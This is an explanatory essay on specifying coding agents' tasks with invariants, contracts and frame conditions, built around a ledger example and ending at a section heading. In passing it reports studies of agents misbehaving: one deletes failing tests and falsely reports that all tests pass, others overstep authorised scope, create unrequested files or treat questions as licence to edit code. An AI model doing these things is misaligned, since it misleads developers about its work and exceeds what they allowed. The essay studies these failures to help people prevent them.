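# Specifying coding agents' tasks through invariants they must preserve

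## Goals, contracts and invariants: the terms and an example

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder with a software project's files and their history), edits files, runs commands and reports that the task is done. A developer usually gives it a goal description, which states what the edit should change, such as "add a transfer fee". This description leaves out nearly everything the program already does, so the agent has to infer what must stay the same. The developer can write some of this down next to the goal, as invariants, postconditions and limits on change, and have a machine check them where possible. Computer scientists developed the vocabulary for such statements from the late 1960s on, with human programmers in mind. Developers now use it for agents too, often loosely.

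### From the request to the final report

An agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's own coding agent, Codex. The model receives the request and answers with a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to change. A surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend together in practice. If asked to add the transfer fee, an agent might search for the function that moves money, read it and a few of the places that call it, edit it, run the tests, fix any failures and finish with "Added the fee, all tests pass."

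The developer gets back changed files and a message about them. In OpenAI's account, the message also signals the end of the turn, so the loop stops when the model stops, whether or not anyone has inspected the work. The loop does not require the message to cover everything the edit changed. A silent violation is a broken invariant that the agent's message does not mention.

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) imitate the form developers use for requests. Their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) has 358 coding tasks based on real GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on the code-hosting site. Each task opens with a short description in the voice of a developer handing out work, followed by a list of constraints, which a bare issue doesn't have.

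### A ledger and its contract

The example is a ledger with three accounts. A holds 500, B holds 200 and Fees holds 0. One function, `transfer(a, b, amount)`, moves money from account a to account b. Amounts are positive whole numbers, and a and b are always different accounts.

```
transfer(a, b, amount)
  precondition     balance(a) >= amount
  postconditions   balance(a) = old balance(a) - amount
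                   balance(b) = old balance(b) + amount
  invariants       no balance is negative
                   A + B + Fees = 700
```

A precondition is what must be true when an operation starts, and the caller is responsible for it. A postcondition is what must be true when the operation returns, and the operation is responsible for it. The word `old` marks a value as it was when the call began. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains this division of duties with the example of a Parisian courier. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilos and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer whose package is over the limit. Similarly, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the operation. If another part of the program calls `transfer(A, B, 600)`, the caller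 is at fault, and the contract doesn't specify what happens next. The function might refuse, crash or reduce A to −100.

An invariant is a property that holds before a change or operation and must still hold after it, though it may fail in between. During a transfer of 100, for example, the balances add up to only 600 after the money has left A and before it reaches B. Meyer requires an invariant to hold only in states that the rest of the program can observe, namely after an object is created and after each operation that outside callers can use. Every such operation must preserve the invariant. The two postconditions above apply only to `transfer`, whereas the requirement that the balances total 700 would also apply to a `refund` function added later.

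The contract of a piece of code is its preconditions, postconditions and invariants together.

A compact notation for all this goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed what textbooks now write as {P} C {Q}. It reads: if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For one call on the ledger:

```
{A = 500, B = 200, Fees = 0}  transfer(A, B, 100)  {A = 400, B = 300, Fees = 0}
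```

Because the definition includes the words "and C finishes", a `transfer` stuck in an endless loop satisfies every such triple. Hoare pointed out that the rules in the paper give no way to prove that a program terminates. An invariant I appears on both sides, as {P and I} C {Q and I}. Hoare's rule for loops rests on the observation that if one pass through the loop keeps a property true, any number of passes will. By the same reasoning, if every operation on the ledger keeps the total at 700, every sequence of operations does too, so nobody has to examine the sequences.

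Hoare also noted that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Making `transfer` faster is an edit of this kind, because the new code has to meet the same contract. Adding a fee changes the contract. If the sender pays a flat fee of 5 on top of the amount, A holds 395 after a transfer of 100, so the old postcondition for a is intentionally false. The precondition also has to change, because a needs enough to cover both the amount and the fee. Both invariants can still hold, since 395 + 300 + 5 is still 700. A developer who asks for the fee has all of this in mind, or would agree to it if asked, but "add a transfer fee" conveys very little of it.

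A frame condition states what an operation or an edit may change, with everything else staying the same. For `transfer`, it would be "only the balances of a and b change". In a ledger of three accounts, this follows from the rest of the contract, because the new balances of a and b and the total of 700 determine the third balance. It no longer follows if a fourth account holding 50 is added and the total in the invariant is raised to 750. Code could then move that 50 into Fees during a transfer and still satisfy every other clause. A frame condition on an edit applies to files instead. It could be to change only the ledger module or, in two of the examples that Zhu and colleagues give, to modify at most three files and to keep the total change under 50 lines.

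### Four kinds of statement that go by one name

People who write instructions for agents use "invariant" to mean at least four different things, and checking whether an agent preserved each one requires different evidence.

| Kind | Example for the ledger | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural invariant | The balances always add up to 700 | The running program, or a proof about it |
| Condition relating the old version to the new | Code that already calls `transfer` keeps working | Both versions, side by side |
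| Structural rule | The ledger module imports no outside library | The text of the code |
| Process rule | Run the tests before reporting; do not edit them | The record of what the agent did |

A behavioural invariant applies to one version of the program at a time, so it can't express a requirement that something stay the same between versions. An agent could rename `transfer` to `move_money` and keep the total at 700 through every call, but every caller that still used the old name would fail. Zhu and colleagues classify such conditions as interface compatibility, with the example of keeping an existing web address and response format. Structural rules concern the form of the code, such as its layers or permitted libraries, and code can satisfy all of them while losing money on each transfer. Process rules concern what the agent may do while working. These categories can overlap. For example,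 "modify only the ledger module" is both a frame condition on the edit and a process rule.

Most published evidence on agents concerns structural and process rules. The *ANCHOR* benchmark indicates the proportions, because Zhu and colleagues derived its 78 kinds of constraint from real exchanges between developers and agents. Of its 2,836 constraints, 1,644 (58%) fall under tool use, workflow, testing and reporting, while 127 (about 4%) concern interface compatibility. None of the 78 kinds is specifically for properties of the program's data, such as the ledger's total. The closest are the 32 rules against side effects, such as a rule to return a new object instead of altering the input.

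*Harness-IF* (2026), another test of instruction following in coding agents, sorts its rules into seven families, none of them specifically about preservation: professional writing, output control, code style, workflow, quantitative limits, conditional logic and tool use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) comes a little closer with a category for scope exclusions, but that category combines "keep Z as-is" with orders not to touch something. A score for "constraint following" should therefore not be taken as a measure of how well an agent preserves a program's behaviour. An agent might forget the required report format half the time but always keep the ledger's total correct, or the other way round.

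### Rules files

Many of these statements are in a rules file rather than in the request. A rules file is a text file in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads as standing instructions. According to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), the common tools read the file automatically at the start of each session, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it with every task. "The balances must always add up to the same total" belongs there because it should still hold after the fee edit and any later ones.

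Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has read both files since September 2026. The median set of instructions is 818 words long and mixes description of the project with rules. The most common specific subject for a rule, found in about half of the repositories, is verifying work before declaring it done, which concerns the agent's process. Language models sorted the instructions by subject, and the human reviewer agreed with their broad subject areas only 43 to 50% of the time, so the finer percentages are rough.

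An earlier survey, *Agent READMEs* (2025), found a similar pattern when it sorted the contents of such files into 16 categories. According to figures that Voria and colleagues quote from that line of work, 69.9% of the files cover implementation details and 62.3% cover build and run commands, while 14.5% cover security and 14.5% cover performance. *Agent READMEs* also found that developers keep working on the files, with 59% to 67% changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes).

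Part of the tilt towards form is probably because researchers can measure form more easily. To study whether agents follow their rules files, Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that a fairly simple function could judge from the changed files, without running anything. Each script receives the files before and after a commit, the commit message and the branch name. Those inputs make it easy to score a naming convention, but usually not a rule about the ledger's total, because somebody has to run the program or reason about it.

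### Two groups of tests

Researchers who do want to grade behaviour run tests, which they usually sort into two groups. *StatePortal* (2026) defines the groups by the tests' results on two versions of a repository, one from before a real repair and one from after it. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old version and passes on the repaired one, so it checks what the repair was meant to change. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so it checks what the repair had to leave alone. An agent given the old version must make the fail-to-pass tests pass and keep the pass-to-pass tests passing.

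A test's label depends on the pair of versions being compared, and researchers determine it by running the test on both. With the flat fee of 5, a test that makes a transfer of 100 and expects Fees to hold 5 fails before the edit and passes after it. A test that expects the three balances to add up to 700 passes both times. A test that expects A to hold 400 passes before the edit and should fail after it, so it belongs in neither group and a grader has to leave it out.

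The pass-to-pass group exists to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before an edit and fails after it. In *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), researchers plant 19 to 27 bugs in a video game and ask an agent to repair them. One model, Hy3, changed a cable car's trigger and dropped a guard condition that the reference repair keeps. The check that the player can move forward then failed, although Hy3 had fixed the bug that check belonged to. An agent's own tests may not reveal a regression. In *TensorBench* (2026), where agents extend a framework for numerical computing, Codex 5.5 had 19 failed attempts in which every test it added passed but an existing test broke.

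*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether a patch produces the wanted behaviour and whether it preserves existing behaviour, since a patch can work on the tested example and break something elsewhere. Passing the old tests is also no evidence that the new feature works. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated removing needless edits from 6,724 agent patches, guided only by pass-to-pass tests (those that pass both before and after the patch), and the procedure removed 2,540 pieces of code that the patches needed.

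A passing test suite covers only the cases that somebody wrote down. Suppose an agent adds the fee but forgets to update the precondition. A test with a transfer of 100 still passes, but a transfer of 498 satisfies the old precondition, costs the sender 503 and leaves A at −3. The invariant "no balance is negative" excludes that outcome for every amount, tested or not.

### The question as an experiment

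Whether adding invariants to the goal lowers the rate of unwanted changes for the same edit is a separate, empirical question. An experimenter could give an agent the ledger and the request "add a flat transfer fee of 5, paid by the sender" a few hundred times, then give it the same request plus the two invariants a few hundred more times. The experimenter would use checks the agent never saw to measure the share of runs that changed something that should have stayed the same. The experimenter would also need to count fail-to-pass test results, because an agent that edits nothing preserves every invariant. A careful version would also need a third arm with irrelevant rules of about the same length, because random rules helped agents as much as curated ones in a preprint that Zarzycki cites.

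## What a goal leaves open and what an invariant rules out

Some of what an invariant adds to a request follows from logic and needs no experiment. Take every version of the program that an agent could leave behind when it stops. A goal G picks out a set of them, all those in which the new feature works as described, and any member of that set meets the request. Each invariant picks out a set too. When a developer states a goal together with invariants I1 to Ik, the acceptable programs are the ones that belong to every set at once:

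```
acceptable  =  G ∩ I1 ∩ I2 ∩ ... ∩ Ik
```

Another invariant can shrink this set or leave it as it was. It can't let in a program that was outside before.

In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) rebuild the basics of programming from sets and check every theorem with a proof assistant. They treat a specification and a program as the same kind of object, with a precondition (a set of starting states) and a postcondition (a pairing of starting states with permitted results). They use the ordinary subset relation to define when a program is correct. A specification can permit many results for one starting state, and whoever writes the program chooses among them.

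A coding agent makes many such choices, and some of them matter only later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make the CronTab package work under Python 3. The agent's change and the human developers' change both passed the tests for that task and for the next one. A later task was to accept `-sun` as the end of a range of weekdays. An agent that started from the developers' version solved it. On the version built from the agent's earlier changes, 8 of 10 tests failed because code unrelated to the task used undefined names. The tests for the first task had left out part of what "work under Python 3" meant.

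### The empty edit

Invariants can't replace the goal. If every invariant held before the edit, the old program P0 belongs to I1, I2 and all the rest, so an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. Adding frame conditions and promises to existing callers doesn't help, because an empty edit preserves those too. Only G excludes P0, because the developer wants something the old program doesn't do.

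Goals and invariants have the same logical form. A requirement is a goal for this edit if P0 violates it and an invariant if P0 satisfies it. For example, "The balances add up to 700" is an invariant if the ledger's balances already add up to 700. If the ledger is already losing money, the same requirement describes a bug to fix, and a developer who pastes it into a rules file has given the agent a second task, perhaps without noticing.

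A list of invariants that all hold today is consistent because P0 satisfies them all, but adding the goal could make it inconsistent.

### A 1% fee on transfers

Suppose the request is "charge a 1% fee on transfers, paid by the sender". An agent might write this:

```
transfer(a, b, amount)
  fee = amount / 100
  balance(a) = balance(a) - amount - fee
  balance(b) = balance(b) + amount
```

The developer's test for the new feature transfers 100 from A to B and checks that A falls from 500 to 399 and B rises from 200 to 300. The code passes, but the balances now add up to 399 + 300 + 0 = 699, which breaks the invariant that they total 700. The function needs one more line to add the missing 1 to Fees, an account the request never mentioned. The invariant doesn't mention a fee, but if 101 leaves A and 100 reaches B, the total can stay at 700 only if the remaining 1 goes to some account. A program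 that checked the total after every call would stop at the first transfer.

The same invariant catches a rounding error. Balances are whole numbers, but the 1% fee on a transfer of 150 is 1.5. If the code rounds the fee up to 2 when it charges A and down to 1 when it credits Fees, each transfer of 150 reduces the total by 1. A test that transfers 100 can't reveal this, because the fee is exactly 1.

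Other mistakes don't change the total. Code that takes 101 from A and gives all 101 to B preserves both invariants, and only the postcondition for b rules it out. Rounding the fee down everywhere also preserves them, but then a transfer of 50 has no fee, and a sender can avoid the fee on 100 by making two transfers of 50. Whether that is acceptable depends on the goal, not the invariants.

### Contracts that have to change

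Another function in the program closes an account by transferring its whole balance elsewhere, so for A it calls `transfer(A, B, 500)`. That call is correct under the old contract, but with the fee, A would have to pay 505 and would end with a balance of −5.

No version of `transfer` can accept every call that was legal before, take the fee from the sender on top of the amount, and keep balances from going negative. Meyer and Weber call a specification infeasible if its precondition admits a starting state for which the postcondition offers no result. Here, that happens when A holds 500 and the amount is 500. Their repair, which they call trimming, removes such states from the precondition. In the ledger, this gives the stricter precondition that the flat fee also needed, `balance(a) >= amount + fee`. The function that closes accounts was correct before the change but now violates this precondition.

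A rule from object-oriented programming tells which changes to a contract are safe for callers. In 1994 Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, worked out when objects of one type can stand in for objects of another. They require that whatever one can prove about objects of the original type must also be true of the replacements. For a single operation, this comes down to two conditions:

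- The old precondition implies the new one. The replacement has to accept every call that the original accepted, and may accept more.
- The new postcondition implies the old one. The replacement has to deliver everything the original promised, and may deliver more.

Liskov and Wing wrote about two types, but their reasoning also applies to two versions of one function. Letting `transfer` accept an amount of 0 is safe because it only weakens the precondition. Strengthening a postcondition is also safe. In their example, a stack, which always removes the newest element, can replace a bag whose `get` operation removes an arbitrary element.

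The fee edit breaks both conditions, because `transfer` now rejects some calls it used to accept and takes more from the sender than before. A compiler wouldn't report an error, because the function's name and arguments stay the same. Liskov and Wing give the example of stacks and queues, whose `put` and `get` operations can look identical even though a program written for one is unlikely to work with the other.

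Other designs for the fee break other callers. For a transfer of 100, they compare as follows:

| Design | A | B | Fees | Precondition | Existing callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender pays on top | 399 | 300 | 1 | Rises to amount + fee | Fail if they send nearly the whole balance |
| Recipient pays | 400 | 299 | 1 | Unchanged | Fail if they rely on the full amount arriving |
| New function charges the fee, `transfer` stays as it was | 400 | 300 | 0 | Unchanged | All keep working, and none pays the fee |

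The balances total 700 in every row. The last design obeys the substitution rule but doesn't meet the goal until someone changes the callers. Its new function must also preserve the invariants, even though no old caller uses it. Liskov and Wing require this of added operations because several users may share one object.

The recipient-pays design has caused financial losses. STA, a cryptocurrency token, deducted 1% from what the recipient got on each transfer. Balancer ran pools that held several tokens, swapped one for another, and kept their own records of how much they held. According to 1inch's *Balancer Pool with STA Deflationary Token Incident*, an attacker used borrowed money to swap another token and STA back and forth 24 times. The pool kept receiving 1% less STA than it recorded, until it held almost none. The attacker then repeatedly traded the tiny remainder for the pool's other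 tokens, and the pool paid out each time without receiving any STA. The Block's *Balancer pools drained of more than $450,000 due to an exploit* (2020) reports Balancer's statement that its system had already undergone two full audits. The loss occurred without anyone editing `transfer`, because the pool's code assumed that recipients get the full amount sent, which STA's recipients did not.

### The frame problem

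A full contract for the fee edit would also state everything the edit leaves unchanged, such as customers' names, the transaction history and the interest calculation. Artificial intelligence researchers met this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up their telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because the premises didn't establish that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, so they had to add that as a premise. The frame problem is that n actions and m changeable facts may require n times m such premises. A program with 40 functions and 200 stored values would need up to 8,000 statements of the form "this function doesn't change that value".

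One remedy McCarthy and Hayes suggested was to list what an action changes and presume the rest unchanged. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* traces a version Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, a default rule that facts persist unless something changes them. The rule remained untested and suspect for years. Later work on logic programming and on satisfiability solvers (programs that search for values that make a formula true) vindicated it and made it a basis for applications.

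Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) described this problem in software in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. A postcondition such as `balance(b) = old balance(b) + amount` constrains only b's balance, so a procedure can satisfy it and also empty every other account.

Specification languages answer this with a "modifies" clause. Liskov and Wing define it as shorthand for a statement about everything that is not on the list. In the ledger's notation, `modifies a, b` means:

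```
for every object x that existed before the call, other than a and b:
    x = old x
```

One short clause listing the objects an operation may change protects thousands of others, including some its author doesn't know about. An operation without such a clause is not allowed to change anything. The postconditions constrain how the listed objects change, using `old` to refer to values from before the operation.

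The clause still lets a listed object change in any way, so the frame problem recurs within that object. Liskov and Wing's bag has both contents and a maximum size, and its `put` operation may modify the bag, so they have to add that the maximum size stays the same. Similarly, `modifies ledger` would be nearly useless because it permits any change to any account. The clause also covers only objects that existed before the call, just as a rule that protects existing files doesn't forbid an agent from creating new ones. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents given narrow coding and file tasks created files that nobody had requested in up to 10.33% of cases.

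A frame condition can also be too strict. If the developer tells the agent to keep `modifies a, b` while charging the fee, the agent can't credit Fees. Taking 101 from A and giving 100 to B then changes the total, which must stay fixed, so the instructions contradict each other. For many edits, "everything else stays the same" is false, so someone has to know which further changes the goal requires.

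The auditors in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) allow for this by separating the core of the request and the collateral changes it needs from expansions of scope and destructive shortcuts. Crediting Fees and repairing the function that closes accounts would be necessary collateral changes for the fee edit, while reformatting the ledger file would be an expansion of scope.

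### Objectives that leave things out

The frame problem concerns what a description permits. AI safety researchers make the stronger argument that an optimiser (a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective) can score higher by damaging what the objective omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot may break many other things, such as the walls or an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues think the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They connect this to the frame problem in a footnote.

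They discuss penalising change to the environment as a general remedy. Its effect depends on how one measures change. A spinning fan, for example, counts as constant under one description and as always changing under another. The number of changed lines is a poor measure in a repository, though it is the obvious one. Renaming a variable throughout the code may touch hundreds of lines without affecting what the program does. The faulty fee edit is one line shorter than the correct one, so a penalty on changed lines would favour it.

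Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the argument into theorems. Their model has these parts:

- The world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises strictly with each of them.
- A shared constraint limits which states are possible. It also rises strictly with each attribute, so lowering one makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective mentions only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises strictly with each of those.
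- The robot pushes this objective as high as it will go, and has no other connection to what the human wants.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

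A low attribute isn't always disastrous, and the second theorem states when it is. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, completely optimising any incomplete objective brings utility to or below any given level, however low, provided the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The converse is also true, so harm isn't guaranteed without the condition.

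In this model, listing some invariants does not move the damage to the unlisted ones. An invariant here means holding an attribute fixed. The exchange in the first proof involves one unmentioned attribute and one mentioned one, so it still works when invariants fix any number of the others. Any attribute that neither the objective nor the invariants cover still ends at its minimum, as it would have without the invariants.

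The answer changes if the robot stops early. Let x, y and z start at 10 each and share a budget of 30, with an objective that includes only x. A robot that stops when x reaches 16 must take 6 from the other two, and might take 3 from each. If an invariant fixes y, all 6 must come from z. So in this model, damage can move to the unlisted attributes when the target is limited. The second theorem also suggests listing first the properties whose worst case would do the most harm.

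One solution is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then an equal gain in utility. This is a frame condition on the whole world, and they expect it to be hard to implement when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In another of their solutions, the human updates the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, if the objective always mentions the attributes that matter most at that moment, and if the world changes slowly enough between updates. If the robot may also destroy things for no gain, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once. For a developer, regular updates would mean reviewing small edits and adding a rule when a new kind of damage appears. The guarantee wouldn't cover an edit of several thousand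 lines made before the first review.

### How far the model fits a coding agent

The assumption of a shared constraint fits worst. Crediting Fees takes one line and doesn't interfere with the fee feature, so an agent that leaves it out hasn't traded the ledger's total for a better score. Most of a program's invariants likewise don't compete with the goal, but some compete with finishing quickly. In an illustrative case from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, an agent fixes a date bug, deletes two failing tests and reports that all tests pass. Deleting a test takes less work than repairing the code behind it, so the vase argument applies directly here.

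Coding agents also rarely optimise without limit. A test suite has a maximum score, and the agent stops when its language model marks the task as done. An agent that someone keeps restarting to improve a measured speed comes closer to unlimited optimisation.

The robot in the theorems has no information about the human's wishes beyond its objective, whereas a language model has learned a good deal about what developers usually want. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this keeps agents within bounds, using harmless requests that an agent could fulfil without overstepping. One request was to tidy a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. Each request came in two versions, which differed only in whether they included a block stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios with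 the block and 17.1% without it. So the agent usually inferred the boundary when it wasn't stated, but far from always. The researchers included only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a cautious one, so 17.1% does not estimate how often the agent oversteps in everyday use.

Both theorems hold for any optimisation method, but in Qu and colleagues' runs, how often a model overstepped depended heavily on the agent product running it. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5% across models, while the three more permissive products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%.

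Agents also gain nothing from much of the damage they do. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task from the astronomy library astropy to add one argument to a function that writes tables. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In a second set-up, a reviewing model's question about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately led the agent to add a new method and remove an existing class variable. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found the same pattern, with agents repeatedly taking a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code.

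Other damage comes from ignorance. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that agents act on incomplete models of their environment, and that some incompleteness is inevitable. An agent that has never opened the file with the account-closing function can't know that the fee breaks that function. An invariant rules out the faulty program whether the fault came from a shortcut, an unnecessary improvement or a file the agent never read.

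Qu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether listing only some invariants shifts damage to the unlisted ones, because the block they removed stated the whole authorised scope. A direct test would state half of the boundaries in each scenario and measure whether agents crossed the other half more often than when the prompt stated none.

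## Contracts in code and checking them at run time

A programmer can also write invariants into the code itself and have the program check them as it runs. Meyer named this practice design by contract and made it part of Eiffel, a programming language he designed in the 1980s. The caller of `transfer` must ensure that the precondition holds, so `transfer` needs no code to handle an account with too little money. The operation must in turn ensure the postconditions, which saves the caller from inspecting the balances afterwards.

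This division of duties also means that a failed check shows which side has the bug. A broken invariant is attributed to the operation. Blame depends on the contract at the time of the check, so after the fee edit, the function that closes accounts is blamed for breaking the stricter precondition, even though nobody has changed that function.

An incomplete contract can also lead the checker to report a bug in the wrong place. The ledger is written for transfers between different accounts, but no clause requires a and b to differ. If a caller runs `transfer(A, A, 100)`, the precondition holds because A has 500. The two postconditions then require A to end with both 400 and 600, so at least one of them fails whatever the code does, and the checker reports a bug in `transfer`. With a second precondition, `a ≠ b`, the same call fails on entry and the checker reports the error in the caller.

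### Contracts in four languages

In Eiffel, the contract of `transfer` looks like this:

```
transfer (a, b: ACCOUNT; amount: INTEGER)
    require
        enough_money: a.balance >= amount
    do
        ...
    ensure
        money_taken: a.balance = old a.balance - amount
        money_given: b.balance = old b.balance + amount
    end
```

The words before the colons are labels, which appear in the error message when a clause fails. The two invariants go into a separate clause at the end of the ledger's class (the unit that groups data with the operations on it). Other languages offer much the same, with some gaps:

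| Language | Preconditions and postconditions | Old value | Invariant on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | `require` and `ensure` inside the operation | `old x` | `invariant` clause of the class |
| Java with JML | Special comments above the method | `\old(x)` | Special comment in the class |
| Ada 2012 | `Pre` and `Post` after the declaration | `x'Old` | `Type_Invariant` on a type |
| C++26 | `pre` and `post` after the parameters | None | None |

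Contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML) are written as comments, which an ordinary Java compiler skips, so a developer needs an extra tool such as OpenJML to turn them into checks. According to *Specifying Reusable Components* (2010), JML adds quantifiers ("for every account") to Java's expressions, whereas Eiffel programmers can express the same thing with existing language features. Ada programmers had contracts before 2012 through SPARK, an extension of the language. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) notes that tools can check SPARK's contracts at run time or statically, without running the program.

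C++ was the last of the four languages to get contracts. According to *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, the committee that maintains the language adopted them into its draft at a meeting in Hagenberg in 2025 and has argued about their design ever since. The vote on C++26, including contracts, took place at a meeting in Croydon in March 2026, according to wrocpp (2026), a site for C++ developers. The GCC compiler has supported contracts since version 16.1, released on April 30, 2026. Besides `pre` and `post`, C++26 has `contract_assert`, for a condition in the middle of a function. It has no equivalent of `old`, so a programmer who wants to check the ledger's postconditions has to copy the balances at the start of `transfer` and compare them at the end.

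Much of the argument concerns what a program should do about a broken contract. think-cell's *Trip Report*, a software company's account of the Hagenberg meeting, lists four modes:

| Mode | Tests the condition | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | The program never notices |
| observe | Yes | Calls a handler, then continues |
| enforce | Yes | Calls a handler, then stops the program |
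| quick_enforce | Yes | Stops the program at once |

The handler is a function that the developer can supply, for example to write to a log. The contract doesn't fix the mode. A GCC user selects it with a compiler option, as wrocpp shows, so the same source text can stop a faulty transfer in one build and let it through in another. In *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable*, Neațu, Alexandrescu and Teodorescu (2025) proposed an extra kind of assertion, marked with an exclamation mark, that always stops the program on failure. According to *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, proposals to change parts of the design had not reached consensus.

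### What the checker does during one call

A run-time checker surrounds the body of an operation with tests. Take the faulty fee edit, which charges A 101 for a transfer of 100 but doesn't credit the fee to any account, and suppose the developer has already updated the precondition and the postconditions to include the fee. A call to `transfer(A, B, 100)` then goes as follows:

1. The checker tests the precondition. A has 500 and needs 101, so it holds. In Eiffel this test runs in the caller just before the call, as *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) explains.
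2. It saves the value of every expression marked `old`, here 500 for A and 200 for B.
3. It runs the body, which leaves A with 399 and B with 300.
4. It tests the postconditions. A has lost 101 and B has gained 100, so both hold.
5. It tests the invariants. No balance is negative, but 399 + 300 + 0 is 699, so the second one fails.
6. It aborts, logs the failure or continues, depending on the settings.

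Aborting doesn't undo step 3. If the balances are in a database, the 1 is still missing after the program stops, unless the code made its changes in a transaction that the database can roll back. If the checker only logs the failure, the faulty transfer goes through and somebody has to read the log to find it.

Step 2 can go wrong unnoticed because saving a list may save only a reference to it, whereas saving a number copies it. Suppose a postcondition requires the transaction history to be one entry longer than before. If the programmer writes `(old history).count`, the checker saves a reference that points to the longer list after the call, so it compares the list with itself. Writing `old history.count` instead saves the number of entries.

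Many checkers also test the invariants on entry. If an invariant fails there, this call to `transfer` can't have caused the failure. Some other code has probably changed the balances without going through the ledger's operations.

### Where run-time checks go wrong

A checker must not test an invariant while an operation has temporarily broken it. Eiffel therefore tests the invariant on calls from other objects, but not when an object calls its own operations.

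This fails with callbacks, where an operation calls a function supplied by another part of the program. Suppose `transfer` takes 100 from A, calls such a function to notify the customer, and only then credits B. The notification function calls the ledger to get its total. Because that call comes from outside, the checker tests the invariant, finds 600 and reports a violation, although `transfer` was about to credit B. A checker that skipped the test would let the notification function print a wrong total. The programmer can avoid both problems by notifying the customer after crediting B. A callback also reverses the duties, because `transfer` is now the caller and has to satisfy the notification function's precondition.

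If `transfer` fails with an error after taking the money from A, its ordinary postconditions never run. C++26 tests postconditions only when a function returns normally, and JML has a separate clause for what must hold when a method ends with an error.

When a program has several threads (parts that run at the same time), a checker can miss violations and report false ones. Suppose account A holds 500 and two threads each transfer 300 out of it. If both test the precondition before either subtracts, both tests pass and A ends at −100. A false alarm can occur when one thread saves A's old balance of 500 and starts a transfer of 100, and another thread takes out 50 before the first tests its postcondition. The first thread then finds 350 where the postcondition requires 400, and the checker reports an error in code that worked correctly. A lock that keeps other threads out from the first test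 to the last prevents both problems. If the precondition test runs in the caller, the caller must take the lock.

An assertion can also change the program it checks. In `assert(withdraw(a, 100))`, the check moves money, so the withdrawal doesn't happen when assertions are off, as they often are. C and C++ programmers usually leave assertions out of release builds, Java skips them unless the user turns them on, and Python drops them when started with the option `-O`. Eiffel developers typically ship a finalized version without the checks.

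If developers turn the checks off for release, they ship a different program from the one they tested. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, objected to this based on his work on flight-control software for military aircraft. Checks slow a program down, which may hide faults that depend on timing, such as the race between two withdrawals. Garlington had also documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with run-time checks on and incorrect code with them off. Testing both versions in full would solve this, but he thought it was already hard to test one version of such a system thoroughly.

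Some clauses also take too long to check on every call. The postconditions of `transfer` involve only two accounts, but both invariants involve every account. In a bank with a million accounts, checking the total after each of 10,000 transfers takes ten billion additions. The frame condition "no other account changes" takes even more work, because the checker has to copy every balance before the call and compare them all afterwards. A developer can instead check the total once a night, but a failure then shows only that something went wrong that day. Garlington doubted that developers would write such conditions, because he expected them to write assertions only for events they thought might occur.

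### How many inputs it takes to see a violation

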